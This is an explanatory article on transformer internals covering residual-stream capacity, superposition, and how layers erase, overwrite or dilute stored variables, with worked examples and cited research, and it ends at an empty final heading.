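# Residual-stream bandwidth, information erasure and the lifetime of stored variables

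## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean to store a variable in it?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, carries a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) from its first layer to its last. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and everything that one layer passes to another goes through it.

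The list has the same length at every layer. This length is the stream's width, $d$. Small models have widths in the hundreds, and large ones can reach tens of thousands. GPT-3, the example in Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. If a late layer uses something an early layer computed, that result has to share the same $d$ numbers with the results of all the layers in between, so researchers ask how full the stream gets and whether anything ever clears it.

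### Reading and writing

A transformer begins with the embedding, a table that holds one starting vector of length $d$ for every token in the vocabulary. Call that vector $x_0$. Each layer $l$ then changes it in two steps, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

Here $\text{attention}_l$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the MLP reads the stream after that sum has been added. At the end, the unembedding takes the dot product of the final vector with one fixed vector per vocabulary entry. These dot products, called logits, are the model's scores for the next token.

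The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components so far, where a component is one attention head, one MLP layer or one MLP neuron. The architecture cannot overwrite earlier outputs, so what layer 3 wrote is still a term in the sum at layer 90, and its contribution disappears only if another term cancels it.

Made of Bugs treats the residual stream vector as an opaque data structure that a program can query, by taking its dot product with another vector to get a single number, or update, by adding a vector to it. An MLP neuron works on one token at a time and does each operation once. It queries the stream with its input vector, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), multiplies its output vector by the result and adds that to the stream.

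An attention head moves information between tokens. Two small projections of the stream determine how much weight each earlier token gets. A third extracts a short vector from each of those tokens, and a fourth writes the weighted average of these vectors into the current token's stream. The short vectors often have 64 or 128 dimensions, so a head moves only a small part of the information the source token holds.

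*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University page, argues that the stream is only additive, a weaker property than linearity, although people often call it linear for the reasons above. This seems right, because what a component adds is generally a nonlinear function of its input, so doubling an early value need not double its later effects. Additivity is still what matters for storage.

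Layer normalisation complicates reading from the residual stream. Before every read, it subtracts the mean of the $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned scales and offsets. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean, for example, just removes one direction. The division varies because it depends on the whole vector, and therefore on everything else that components have written for that token.

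### A variable in four dimensions

A variable is an intermediate value that one component writes along a direction or into a subspace of the residual stream, and that a later component uses. By this definition, a fact that no later layer reads is not a variable, even if researchers can decode it from the stream.

Take a stream with $d = 4$ that already holds the value 2 along the direction $a = \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The vector is then $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Now a neuron stores the value 3 along $b = \tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which means that it adds $(1.5, -1.5, 1.5, -1.5)$. The stream becomes

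$$(2.5,\; -0.5,\; 0.5,\; -2.5).$$

A later component recovers the 3 by taking the dot product with $b$, which gives $\frac{1}{2}(2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5) = 3$. The dot product with $a$ still gives 2. These values can be recovered even though no single coordinate is 2 or 3, and neither result includes any of the other value because $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular.

Layer normalisation changes the value the reader receives. The standard deviation of those four entries is about 1.8, so a read along $b$ gives 1.66 instead of 3. If another component then writes 6 along a third perpendicular direction, $c = \tfrac12(1, -1, -1, 1)$, the standard deviation rises to 3.5 and the same read gives 0.86. The value stored along $b$ is still 3, but its share of the normalised stream has roughly halved, an effect called dilution that is easy to mistake for deletion.

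The example used scalar variables, each stored as a number along one direction. A categorical variable, such as which of the ten digits a token is, can be stored in a subspace with one direction per possible value. The actual value's direction gets a 1 and the others get 0 (a one-hot code). *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, uses both encodings. One model it compiles computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input embedding, one for the indicator of "x" and one for the running fraction. One-hot codes take up many dimensions. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), $m$ variables with $k$ possible values each take up $mk$ dimensions in total.

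Training can produce a layout of the stream similar to the one a compiler assigns by design. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer of width 512 on 17-line programs made of assignments such as "b = 8" and "q = b", with a query for one variable's value on the last line. The model answered more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly. To find where the values were stored, they reduced the stream at the right-hand side of each assignment to 256 principal components and trained sparse classifiers on these. The classifiers identified 10 components for the number and 26 for the variable name. Swapping only these components between runs on two different programs succeeded in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names.

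These count as variables, rather than merely decodable facts, because of the swap. The counts also equal the number of digits and of letters, as a one-hot code would require, but a sparse selection of components can't show that the model uses such a code. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so the method would probably miss a slight overlap between the two subspaces. Together the subspaces account for at most 36 of the 512 dimensions, so the two variables had ample room on this small task.

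### Why a variable need not sit on a coordinate

We should expect slanted directions like those in the four-dimensional example. If we apply any rotation $R$ to the stream and to every vector that reads from it or writes to it, each dot product stays the same, because $(Rr)\cdot(Rx) = r\cdot x$. The model then computes the same function with different coordinates. This is what people mean when they say the stream has no privileged basis.

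In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the argument on a 200-million-parameter model with slightly simplified normalisation. Randomly rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. But after ordinary training, 20 to 60 of the baseline model's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. When the researchers trained new models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, these outliers vanished from the stream and performance stayed the same, so transformers evidently don't need them.

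They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up on the LessWrong forum, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam would matter. If you rotate the parameters, train, and rotate back, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. A model can still come to use a side effect of the optimiser. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced the last-layer outliers of many modern models to a heuristic of constantly predicting frequent words.

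So the architecture has no preferred axes, but this is only roughly true of trained models. Finding free room in a stream therefore requires looking for unused directions rather than counting coordinates that stay near zero.

### Sharing at the same time, and sharing in turn

Ignoring normalisation, four dimensions can hold four variables along the perpendicular directions $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1)$. A fifth variable's direction must overlap with at least one of them. For example, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ has a dot product of ½ with each of the four, so storing a value of 1 along it adds an error of ½ when any of the other variables is read. This error is called interference. Superposition means storing more variables than dimensions at the same time, along directions that are not all perpendicular.

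This arrangement is close to useless when all five variables are in use at once, but the overlap is harmless if they are sparse enough. Suppose at most one variable is ever non-zero, and its value is then 1. The correct read gives 1 and the wrong reads give at most ½, so a neuron that subtracts ½ before applying its ReLU outputs zero for every wrong read.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that small networks learn solutions of this kind. Given five features (their term for properties that a network represents) and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse enough, networks stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

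A wide stream can hold many more features with little interference than a four-dimensional one, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. Made of Bugs reports a suspicion that transformers use this to hold far more than $d$ features. Some interference remains, however, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, still treat interference in a model's weights as a central issue for explaining the model as a whole rather than one example at a time.

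Five variables can also pass through four dimensions without overlap between variables in use, as long as they are not all live at once. A variable is live from when a component writes it until the last component that needs it has read it. Suppose one head is the last component to need the 3 along $b$. After that head has read it, a later component can erase the 3 by reading it and adding −3 along $b$. Another component can then write a new variable, say 5, along the same direction, and its readers will get 5. Without the erasure, they would get 8. Sequential reuse means writing a new variable into directions that held an earlier variable that is no longer needed.

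The architecture does not determine whether a model gives each result its own subspace. Tracr does so for the whole depth of the network, whereas *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents a constructed system that writes a variable's values into the same subspace that stores them.

Variables can share space in the residual stream through superposition or sequential reuse. In superposition, the variables are live together, and each read carries an error that the model has to tolerate or filter out. In sequential reuse, only one of them is live at any given layer, so reads can be exact, but a component has to clear the old variable at the right depth. The two are easy to confuse from the weights because both can involve two components whose output vectors point in similar directions. Telling them apart requires knowing when each variable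 appeared and when it stopped mattering.

The lifetime of a variable is the span of layers from where it is written to where it is gone. A variable can count as gone when the written vector is no longer present in the stream, when a trained classifier can no longer read its value, or when changing the value no longer changes the model's output. These criteria can give very different lifetimes, so any reported lifetime needs to state which one it uses. For example, if no component uses a value after layer 10, changing it after that layer doesn't affect the output, but a classifier may still read it perfectly up to the last layer.

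In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues suggested that demand for room in the stream is very high, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They suggested that, perhaps for this reason, some heads and neurons clear directions that other layers have filled. They called the evidence "hints". The suggestion contains three separate claims: room is short, components erase information, and they do so to free room.

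Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Room could be short, and models could cope through superposition alone. Components could erase information even with plenty of room, for instance to withdraw an earlier guess at the next word, and the 2021 paper allows that the deletion may happen only in some cases. Even if a model is short of room and erases often, that wouldn't show that it erases to free up room. Better evidence would be new variables moving into the cleared directions, or erasure becoming more common as the stream gets narrower.

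## Is the residual stream too narrow for what layers write to it?

Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream is short of room because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions ($d$). Each MLP layer typically has $4d$ neurons, and whatever a component writes stays in the stream until another cancels it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the first 25 MLP layers have $100d$ neurons that write to the stream, and the last 25 have another $100d$ that read the result. With $d = 4{,}096$, that is 409,600 neurons on each side of a vector with 4,096 entries. Attention heads add to the total, since in the standard design the heads of one layer together produce $d$ more output dimensions. Elhage and colleagues conclude that layers have to communicate in superposition.

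In wide models, the vocabulary takes up little of the residual stream, so most of the stream starts out free for intermediate results. The same researchers ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on embeddings and unembeddings. In wide models, both sets were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. When the researchers pooled the two sets, some dimensions served both and others only one. They give no percentages, though, and a direction with low variance can still matter for a rare word.

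### From neurons to variables

The ratio of 100 to 1 is a poor measure of how much room the model needs, because it counts everything that could write to the stream. A ReLU neuron adds nothing on tokens where its input is negative. If 1% of the 409,600 neurons fired on a given token, there would be 4,096 writes, or one per dimension.

Theories of superposition rely on this kind of sparsity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that no single input needs more than a small number of concepts, although the total number a model can represent may be enormous.

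Neurons also don't match variables one to one. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes a network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs using only 50 neurons. In the solution they traced, each input used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Counting neurons would have given half the true number of variables. It would give too many in a model where several neurons jointly compute one result and do nothing else.

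The writes might also overlap so heavily that they fill only part of the stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, checked this at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. They computed the effective rank of each type of activation from 10 million vectors. It is 10 if the vectors vary equally along ten perpendicular directions and not at all along the others, and lower if a few of the ten dominate. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for both MLP outputs and the stream itself.

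They then rebuilt each activation using only its strongest directions and ran the rest of the model. They needed 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the stream to recover over 99% of the performance lost when they zeroed the activation. Correlation between writes therefore reduces the number of dimensions needed for attention outputs, but barely reduces it for the MLPs, which account for most of the neuron count.

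These figures make it unlikely that the middle of this model has a large block of directions that are never used. They don't show that the stream is crowded for any one token, because they pool millions of tokens. A model that stored only one variable per token could also reach a high effective rank if that variable differed from token to token.

Finally, the stream only needs room for live variables, meaning those that later components will still use. By layer 25, much of what the early layers wrote may no longer be live. That lowers the demand for space but doesn't free any by itself, because a dead variable stays in the sum and interferes with reading the live ones until something cancels it. How much it interferes depends on how many variables the stream can hold at once.

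### How many variables fit

The residual stream can store $d$ scalars along perpendicular directions, but storing more causes large read errors if all the variables are in use. Suppose that $n > d$ variables vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Shi and colleagues show that any set of linear readers then has a total expected squared error of at least $(n-d)\sigma^2$. Each variable beyond the $d$-th raises this minimum by $\sigma^2$, the same error as leaving one variable out and always guessing its average.

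So a stream can usefully hold more than $d$ variables only if most of them are zero at any given time. Let $n$ be the number of candidates, meaning all the variables that have a direction in the stream, and let $k$ be the number that are non-zero for one token at one layer. Give each candidate a random direction of length 1. The dot product of two such directions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is $1/64$ at $d = 4{,}096$. If the $k$ other active variables all have the value 1, a reader picks up $k$ of these small overlaps. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel and the typical error is

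$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{k/d}.$$

This gives 0.16 for 100 other active variables and 0.49 for 1,000, when the value to be read is itself 1.

Typical errors can hide bad cases. If the 100 overlaps happened to have the same sign, they would add up to $100/64$, or about 1.6, which is ten times the typical error. A guarantee for every possible combination has to cover such cases, and this makes it much more expensive. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked what width allows one fixed linear reader per variable to recover its value within an error $\varepsilon$, for every combination of at most $k$ active variables with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough and that a width of order

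$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

is necessary, with constants that depend on $\varepsilon$.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ overlaps add up, so each must be at most about $\varepsilon/k$. Overlaps of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ are unavoidable once $n$ is well above $d$, so $\sqrt{d}$ has to grow in proportion to $k$.

That reasoning applies when a variable is read along the same direction it was written in. A model can also use a different direction for reading. Two variables can then have similar writing directions without interfering, provided each writing direction is perpendicular to the other variable's reading direction. The lower bound holds for these schemes too, and Garg and colleagues show that giving the reader a bias and an activation function doesn't help significantly. The bound holds only up to a limit on $k$, which is about 36 active variables for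 a million candidates and $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$.

A decoder that exploits sparsity can do much better than one that takes a single dot product per variable. It searches for the set of values with the smallest total absolute size that would produce the observed vector. Classical results on compressed sensing show that this search recovers up to $k$ active values exactly at a width of order $k\log(n/k)$, if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. With a million candidate variables and all the unknown constants set to 1 for illustration, a width of 4,096 would allow about 17 active variables under the $k^2\log n$ formula and about 540 with sparse decoding.

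Attention heads and neurons read by dot product, so the first figure seems closer to what a single component can do. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative form of sparse decoding, so the second figure may be achievable. But the iterations would take computation the model could use for something else.

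Vompa's own result concerns a less demanding guarantee. He fixes one set of active variables, draws the directions at random, and asks that all $n$ linear readers be accurate with high probability. Without noise, a sufficient width is

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The width now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. With a million candidates, a width of 4,096 and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula guarantees errors below 0.31 for 10 active variables, but only below 0.97 for 100. That is far above the typical error of 0.16 because it has to hold for the unluckiest of a million readers.

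In all these formulas the number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so adding candidates takes little extra width, but too many variables active at once can overload the stream. Computing many variables is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of sparse Boolean tasks. A network of width $d$ with fixed depth and precision can handle every task in such a family only if the number of outputs is at most of order $d^2/\log d$, whereas the same width can represent exponentially many features. This suggests that a model would reach its limit on computing new variables well before it ran out of directions for them.

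Even then, the vector has room for the information, but simple dot products can't extract it reliably. If each of its 4,096 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector can carry 32,768 bits. Specifying which 1,000 of a million candidates are active takes about 11,400 bits.

### What dead variables cost

Suppose a component reads one variable while 1,000 others are active, of which 100 are live and 900 are dead. The typical error is 0.49. If earlier components had erased the dead variables, it would be 0.16. Without erasure, the stream would have to be ten times as wide, with 40,960 dimensions, to reduce the error as much.

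A neuron that fires when its reading exceeds ½ can fire by mistake when the variable it detects is absent. This happens in about one case in six with all 1,000 other variables active, and in about one case in 1,500 once the dead ones are gone. Vompa notes that layer normalisation doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, since it scales both by the same factor.

This quantitative case for erasure assumes random directions and equal sizes. A stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold 1,001 perpendicular directions, so training could remove the interference within any one group of that size. It can't do so for every group drawn from a million candidates, but it could favour variables that often occur together. Overlap can even help when two variables tend to agree. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions that reinforce each other, although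 this causes problems with unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". If trained models arrange their directions this well, dead variables interfere less than the calculation implies.

The assumption of equal sizes is also doubtful. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the length of the residual-stream vector grows exponentially over the layers in several models, and that the output matrices that write to the stream grow at a similar rate. An old variable may therefore be small next to a recent one. If the 900 dead variables were half the size of the live ones, the error before erasure would be 0.28 instead of 0.49. At a tenth of the size, they would add almost nothing to the error from the 100 live ones, so erasing them would barely reduce it.

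But growth increases the relative error of an old variable that is still live. If the 100 other live variables are twice its size, its relative error is 0.31 even with no dead variables. Erasure should help most when the dead variables are large, recent and close to the directions that later components read.

The fall to 0.16 is also a best case because it assumes perfect erasure. A component that erases a variable first has to read it, and that reading is subject to the same interference as any other. If it reads 1.49 when the true value is 1, subtracting that reading leaves −0.49. The figures of 100 and 900 are illustrative, and the benefit of erasure in a trained model depends on how many dead variables it carries, which has to be measured.

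### From one layer to many

All these bounds apply to a single point in the network, where one vector holds every variable and a set of readers must recover them. Shi and colleagues looked for a published capacity bound that covers features distributed across layers and didn't find one. No accepted result establishes how many variables a stream can carry when components write and read them at different depths.

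The single-point bounds don't easily extend to this case. A variable only has to be readable at the layers that use it, so a model could tolerate heavy interference in between if it removed the interference before the variable was next read. But a small error in what a component reads causes a small error in what it writes, and these errors can build up with depth.

There is a bound for one attention layer. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studied how many relations of the form "token A should attend to token B" a layer can store. He measured the layer's budget by its total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the number of dimensions each head uses to compare tokens. To store $r$ relations among $v$ items with embeddings of width $d$, the total key dimension has to be at least of order

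$$\frac{r}{d}\,\log\frac{v^2}{r}.$$

Halving the width thus also doubles the key dimensions that the bound requires for finding the right token. In Adler's experiments, single layers switched sharply between failure and success around the predicted budget. But the model covers only where a head attends, and he explicitly leaves out routing over several layers.

Recurrent networks offer a closer parallel for storage over time, since they also keep old and new values in one vector. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. With a two-dimensional state, selected solutions maintained five features at zero delay, three at a delay of one step, two at two steps and one at three or more. However, these networks apply the same weights at every step, while a transformer has different weights in each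 layer and could treat each variable differently.

The survey also describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues for running deep Boolean circuits inside a narrower network. It alternates layers that compute with layers that correct accumulated errors, so the network needs twice the depth of the circuit. For a circuit of width $c$ with at most $k$ values active at any stage, the network needs a width of order $c^{2/3}k^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The argument is still a proof sketch, and it shows what a designed network could do but doesn't set a limit for trained ones. It suggests, though, that a deep network can compute in superposition if some of its layers correct errors.

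## How can a layer erase something when it can only add?

A layer can erase a value by reading it and adding its negative. The erasure is only as accurate as the reading, and both overlapping variables and layer normalisation distort what a component reads. The mechanisms are easiest to follow if we ignore normalisation at first.

### Cancelling a value

Let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The part of the stream $x$ that lies along $u$ is $(u\cdot x)\,u$, and multiplying $x$ by the matrix $-uu^\top$ gives the negative of that part. An attention head can do this multiplication. Its value matrix $W_V$ extracts the short vector and its output matrix $W_O$ writes it, so the product $W_OW_V$ determines what the head adds to the stream. If the product is $-uu^\top$ and the head attends only to its own token, the stream becomes

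$$x - uu^\top x,$$

which has nothing left along $u$ and is otherwise unchanged.

An attention head can nearly erase a value stored along $u$, but it usually can't erase it completely. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so when there are earlier tokens to attend to, the weight $a$ on the current token is below 1. The head then removes a fraction $a$ of the value and leaves $1-a$. With $a = 0.9$, a stored 3 shrinks to 0.3. The other tenth of the attention goes to earlier tokens, so the head also subtracts a tenth of whatever they hold along $u$. If they hold nothing there, the result is still 0.3, but if they hold −3, it is 0.6.

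The size of the short vector limits how much one head can clear. If that vector has 128 dimensions, $W_OW_V$ has rank at most 128, so the head can clear at most 128 perpendicular directions. Clearing an entire stream of width 4,096 would take 32 such heads.

An MLP neuron can cancel a value if its input vector is $u$ and its output vector is $-u$. With ReLU, this neuron turns a stored 3 into 0, but it doesn't fire on a stored −3, so that value remains. A second neuron with input $-u$ and output $u$ clears the negative values. Together the two neurons add $-(u\cdot x)\,u$, because $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$ for every number $z$. The same identity holds for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use. A one-hot code has no negative values, so it needs only one ReLU neuron per direction.

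An MLP layer with $4d$ neurons can form $2d$ pairs, twice the number needed to clear all $d$ directions. Each neuron also reads only its own token, so it doesn't mix in information from other tokens as an attention head does.

Neurons and attention heads can both erase conditionally. Suppose the value along $u$ is 3, and a perpendicular direction $f$ holds 1 while some later layer has yet to read that value, and 0 otherwise. A neuron with input vector $u - 10f$ and output vector $-u$ computes $\text{ReLU}(3 - 10) = 0$ when $f$ holds 1, so the value stays. When $f$ holds 0, the neuron computes 3 and subtracts it along $u$, which erases the value. A head can do the same by attending to a different token whenever the value should be kept.

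### Erasing when variables overlap

Suppose one variable has the value 2 along $u = (1, 0)$ and another has the value 1 along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The stream is $2u + v = (2.6, 0.8)$. Reading along $v$ gives $0.6 \times 2.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 2.2$ instead of 1, because the first variable interferes. If no later layer needs the first variable, erasing it should bring the reading down to 1.

The matrix $-uu^\top$ fails to do this because it reads 2.6 along $u$, of which 0.6 belongs to the second variable, and subtracts all of it. The stream becomes $(0, 0.8)$, and reading along $v$ now gives 0.64. A better component reads along $r = (1, -0.75)$, which gives $2.6 - 0.6 = 2$. Subtracting $2u$ leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, and reading along $v$ gives 1.

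The second method works because $r\cdot u = 1$ and $r\cdot v = 0$. To erase a variable cleanly in superposition, a component needs a read direction orthogonal to the directions of the other live variables, and it has to apply $-ur^\top$ instead of $-uu^\top$. The drawback is that $r$ has a length of 1.25, so it picks up 25% more random interference from elsewhere than $u$ would. If $u$ and $v$ had a dot product of 0.95 instead of 0.6, $r$ would have to be 3.2 long. Once the other variables' directions span the whole stream, no $r$ can be orthogonal to all of them, and the best a component can do is avoid the ones that are usually active at the same time.

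The harm done by the crude method depends on which component reads the stream next. A component that reads the second variable along $(0, 1.25)$ gets 1 before and after erasure with either method, because this direction is perpendicular to $u$. Erasure therefore helps only components that have to read partly along $u$. For them, even the crude method may be an improvement, since it changes the reading from 2.2 to 0.64, which is closer to the correct value of 1.

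### Overwriting in one step

If a new value should take the old one's place, a component can add the difference between them. To replace a 3 with a 5, it adds 2. In general, writing a new value $y$ along $u$ means

$$x \;\to\; x + (y - r\cdot x)\,u,$$

with the same $r$ as before. This is the delta rule, and some newer architectures build a version of it into every layer. If the component adds only a fraction $\beta$ of the difference, the result is a mixture with a share $\beta$ of the new value and $1-\beta$ of the old.

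An ordinary layer can get the same result with two parallel components, one that erases the old value and one that writes the new one. Either way, some component has to read the old value at the same depth where the new one is written.

### What normalisation does to an eraser

Components read the stream after layer normalisation has divided it by its standard deviation $\sigma$, but they add their output to the unnormalised stream. A component that erases a stored value of 3 therefore reads $3/\sigma$ and has to write −3. Its weights are fixed, so it can only multiply by a typical value of $\sigma$.

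In the four-dimensional example, the stream held 2 along $a$ and 3 along $b$, and $\sigma$ was about 1.8. A pair of neurons that multiplies its reading by 1.8 erases the 3 exactly. But when another component had also written 6 along $c$, $\sigma$ rose to 3.5, so the same pair would remove only 1.55 of the 3 and leave 1.45, even though the 6 was perpendicular to $b$. If $\sigma$ is only 10% higher than expected, about 9% of the value remains.

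Exact erasure is possible in principle, even with normalisation. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) hand-designed transformers that erase and overwrite without error. They needed this because their models repeat the same block of layers, and leftovers from one round would corrupt the next. Each layer selects certain coordinates with a mask and then normalises only those. If the selected coordinates hold a vector of length 1, the layer recovers it exactly, up to a constant factor that the weights can absorb, and so can subtract it.

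For vectors of other lengths, Merrill and Sabharwal have a later layer repeat the computation that produced the vector, but with all signs flipped, so its output is the exact negative. This works only if the original inputs are still in the stream. Their model for recognising regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can check, also overwrites stored values. Selected tokens hold running products for stretches of the string, and each round replaces an old product with one for a longer stretch by adding the new product minus the old one.

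The construction depends heavily on the mask, which stops unrelated variables from changing the scale, whereas ordinary transformers normalise the whole vector at once. It shows that exact erasure is possible in a stream that layers can only add to, but it gives little evidence about whether training finds anything similar.

### Drowning out instead of cancelling

A model could also leave the old value in place and write everything new at a larger size. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, suggested that models do this. They measured the norm (the length) of the stream in a range of language models. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers, the stream becomes nearly five times as long, so a value that no layer changes keeps about a fifth of its original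 share of the stream. That share halves roughly every 16 layers.

Their favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it hard to cancel an existing feature but easy to overshadow it by making new features 4.5% larger. They had some evidence of how the growth arises, since the output-value matrices of the attention heads grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. MLP outputs also grew at the observed rate from layers 30 to 43 when every layer received normalised random vectors, though these outputs were much larger than real ones. They said they could only guess why a model would do this.

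Some of Heimersheim and Turner's results count against a strict version of that guess. In several models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream got shorter over some layers, which can't happen unless components cancel part of it. They suggest that these models may predict $\sigma$ well enough to delete part of the stream. They also accept that their argument fails at the beginning-of-sequence token, where the stream is the same for every text and its scale is entirely predictable.

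The stream's growth rate also differs somewhat from the rate at which a stored variable fades. Heimersheim and Turner noticed that the stream grows far faster than it would if layer outputs were uncorrelated with it, so the outputs probably point partly in the stream's existing direction. A variable that later layers reinforce in this way keeps its share of the stream, while the rest fades.

Later measurements confirm that the stream grows, but the rate varies a lot. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it covers. At these rates, a value that no layer changes would lose half its share of the stream in about 7, 9 and 2.5 layers respectively. The growth isn't always steady, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) found it concentrated in the final blocks of GPT-2 Small and Medium. *LayerRoPE*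 (2026) describes rapid growth as a general feature of transformers, with the stream often growing by several orders of magnitude from the embeddings to the last layers.

The stream's growth also makes it harder for late layers to overwrite what earlier layers wrote. Suppose that $L$ layers have each added an independent vector of length 1. Their sum has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$, so, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out, the next layer has to write a vector about $\sqrt{L}$ long to overwrite it. After 36 layers, that is six times the length of each earlier write. If a layer's writes don't grow with the stream, they can have almost no effect. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes this point for layers that normalise the stream before reading it, since an update that would substantially rotate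 a short stream barely rotates a long one.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The residual stream grew rapidly, while the outputs of the attention and MLP layers grew more slowly. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Most layers in the second half of this model are therefore poorly placed to outweigh what the first half wrote.

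Dilution shrinks live and dead variables alike, so a model that needs an old value in a late layer has to refresh it. Heimersheim thought it plausible that models have a few amplification circuits for this. Dilution also doesn't remove anything. If a value has shrunk to a fifth of its original share of the stream, a reader with a weight five times as large can recover it in full, but this also magnifies the interference from newer variables.

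### Signs of erasure in the weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed two signs of cancellation that should appear in a model's weights. For a neuron, the sign is a strongly negative cosine between its input and output weights. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is −1 for the neuron that reads $u$ and writes $-u$. For a head, the sign is large negative eigenvalues in $W_OW_V$, together with attention mainly to the present token. An eigenvalue of −1 means the matrix turns some direction into its negative, as $-uu^\top$ does with $u$.

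The neuron with the input vector $u - 10f$ illustrates Elhage and colleagues' caution that deletion may be conditional. It clears a value or spares it depending on a flag, and its weights don't reveal how often the flag is set. (Its cosine is only about −0.1, so a search for strongly negative values would also miss it.)

A component can also have a strong signature without erasing anything. The cosine doesn't measure size, so a neuron with a cosine of −1 turns a stored 3 into −3 if its weights are twice the size needed to erase it, and leaves 2.97 if they are a hundredth of that size. A head with an eigenvalue of −1 clears nothing from the current token if it attends to another token, because it writes the negative of that token's value. A component may also push against a direction to correct a value that later layers still use, such as an overconfident guess at the next word.

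Real erasers can also lack the signature. In the two-dimensional example, the crude eraser reads and writes along the same line and has a cosine of −1, while the clean one reads along $r$ and has a cosine of −0.8, so a search by cosine would rank the worse eraser higher. The eigenvalue test gives both the same result, because $-ur^\top$ also turns $u$ into $-u$. Both tests would miss Merrill and Sabharwal's flipped computation, since it reads the original inputs in one set of coordinates and clears its target in another.

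Csordás and colleagues looked at activations instead of weights, computing the cosine between each layer's output and the stream it was added to. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing, zero as writing something new and a positive cosine as strengthening what is there. In Llama 3.1 70B, after an early positive phase, the cosine was negative for most of the first half of the layers, then turned positive around the middle.

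This measures what a layer really adds, but they name two limits. The interpretation assumes perpendicular features, which superposition violates, and a layer that erases and writes at once combines both effects in one number. The first problem appears with $u$ and $v$. If the stream holds $2u$ and a component writes a new variable with the value −1 along $v$, the cosine is −0.6, yet the component has erased nothing. To establish erasure, one has to identify what an earlier component wrote, check that a later one removes it, and test whether the removal depends on having read it.

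### Does erased information really disappear?

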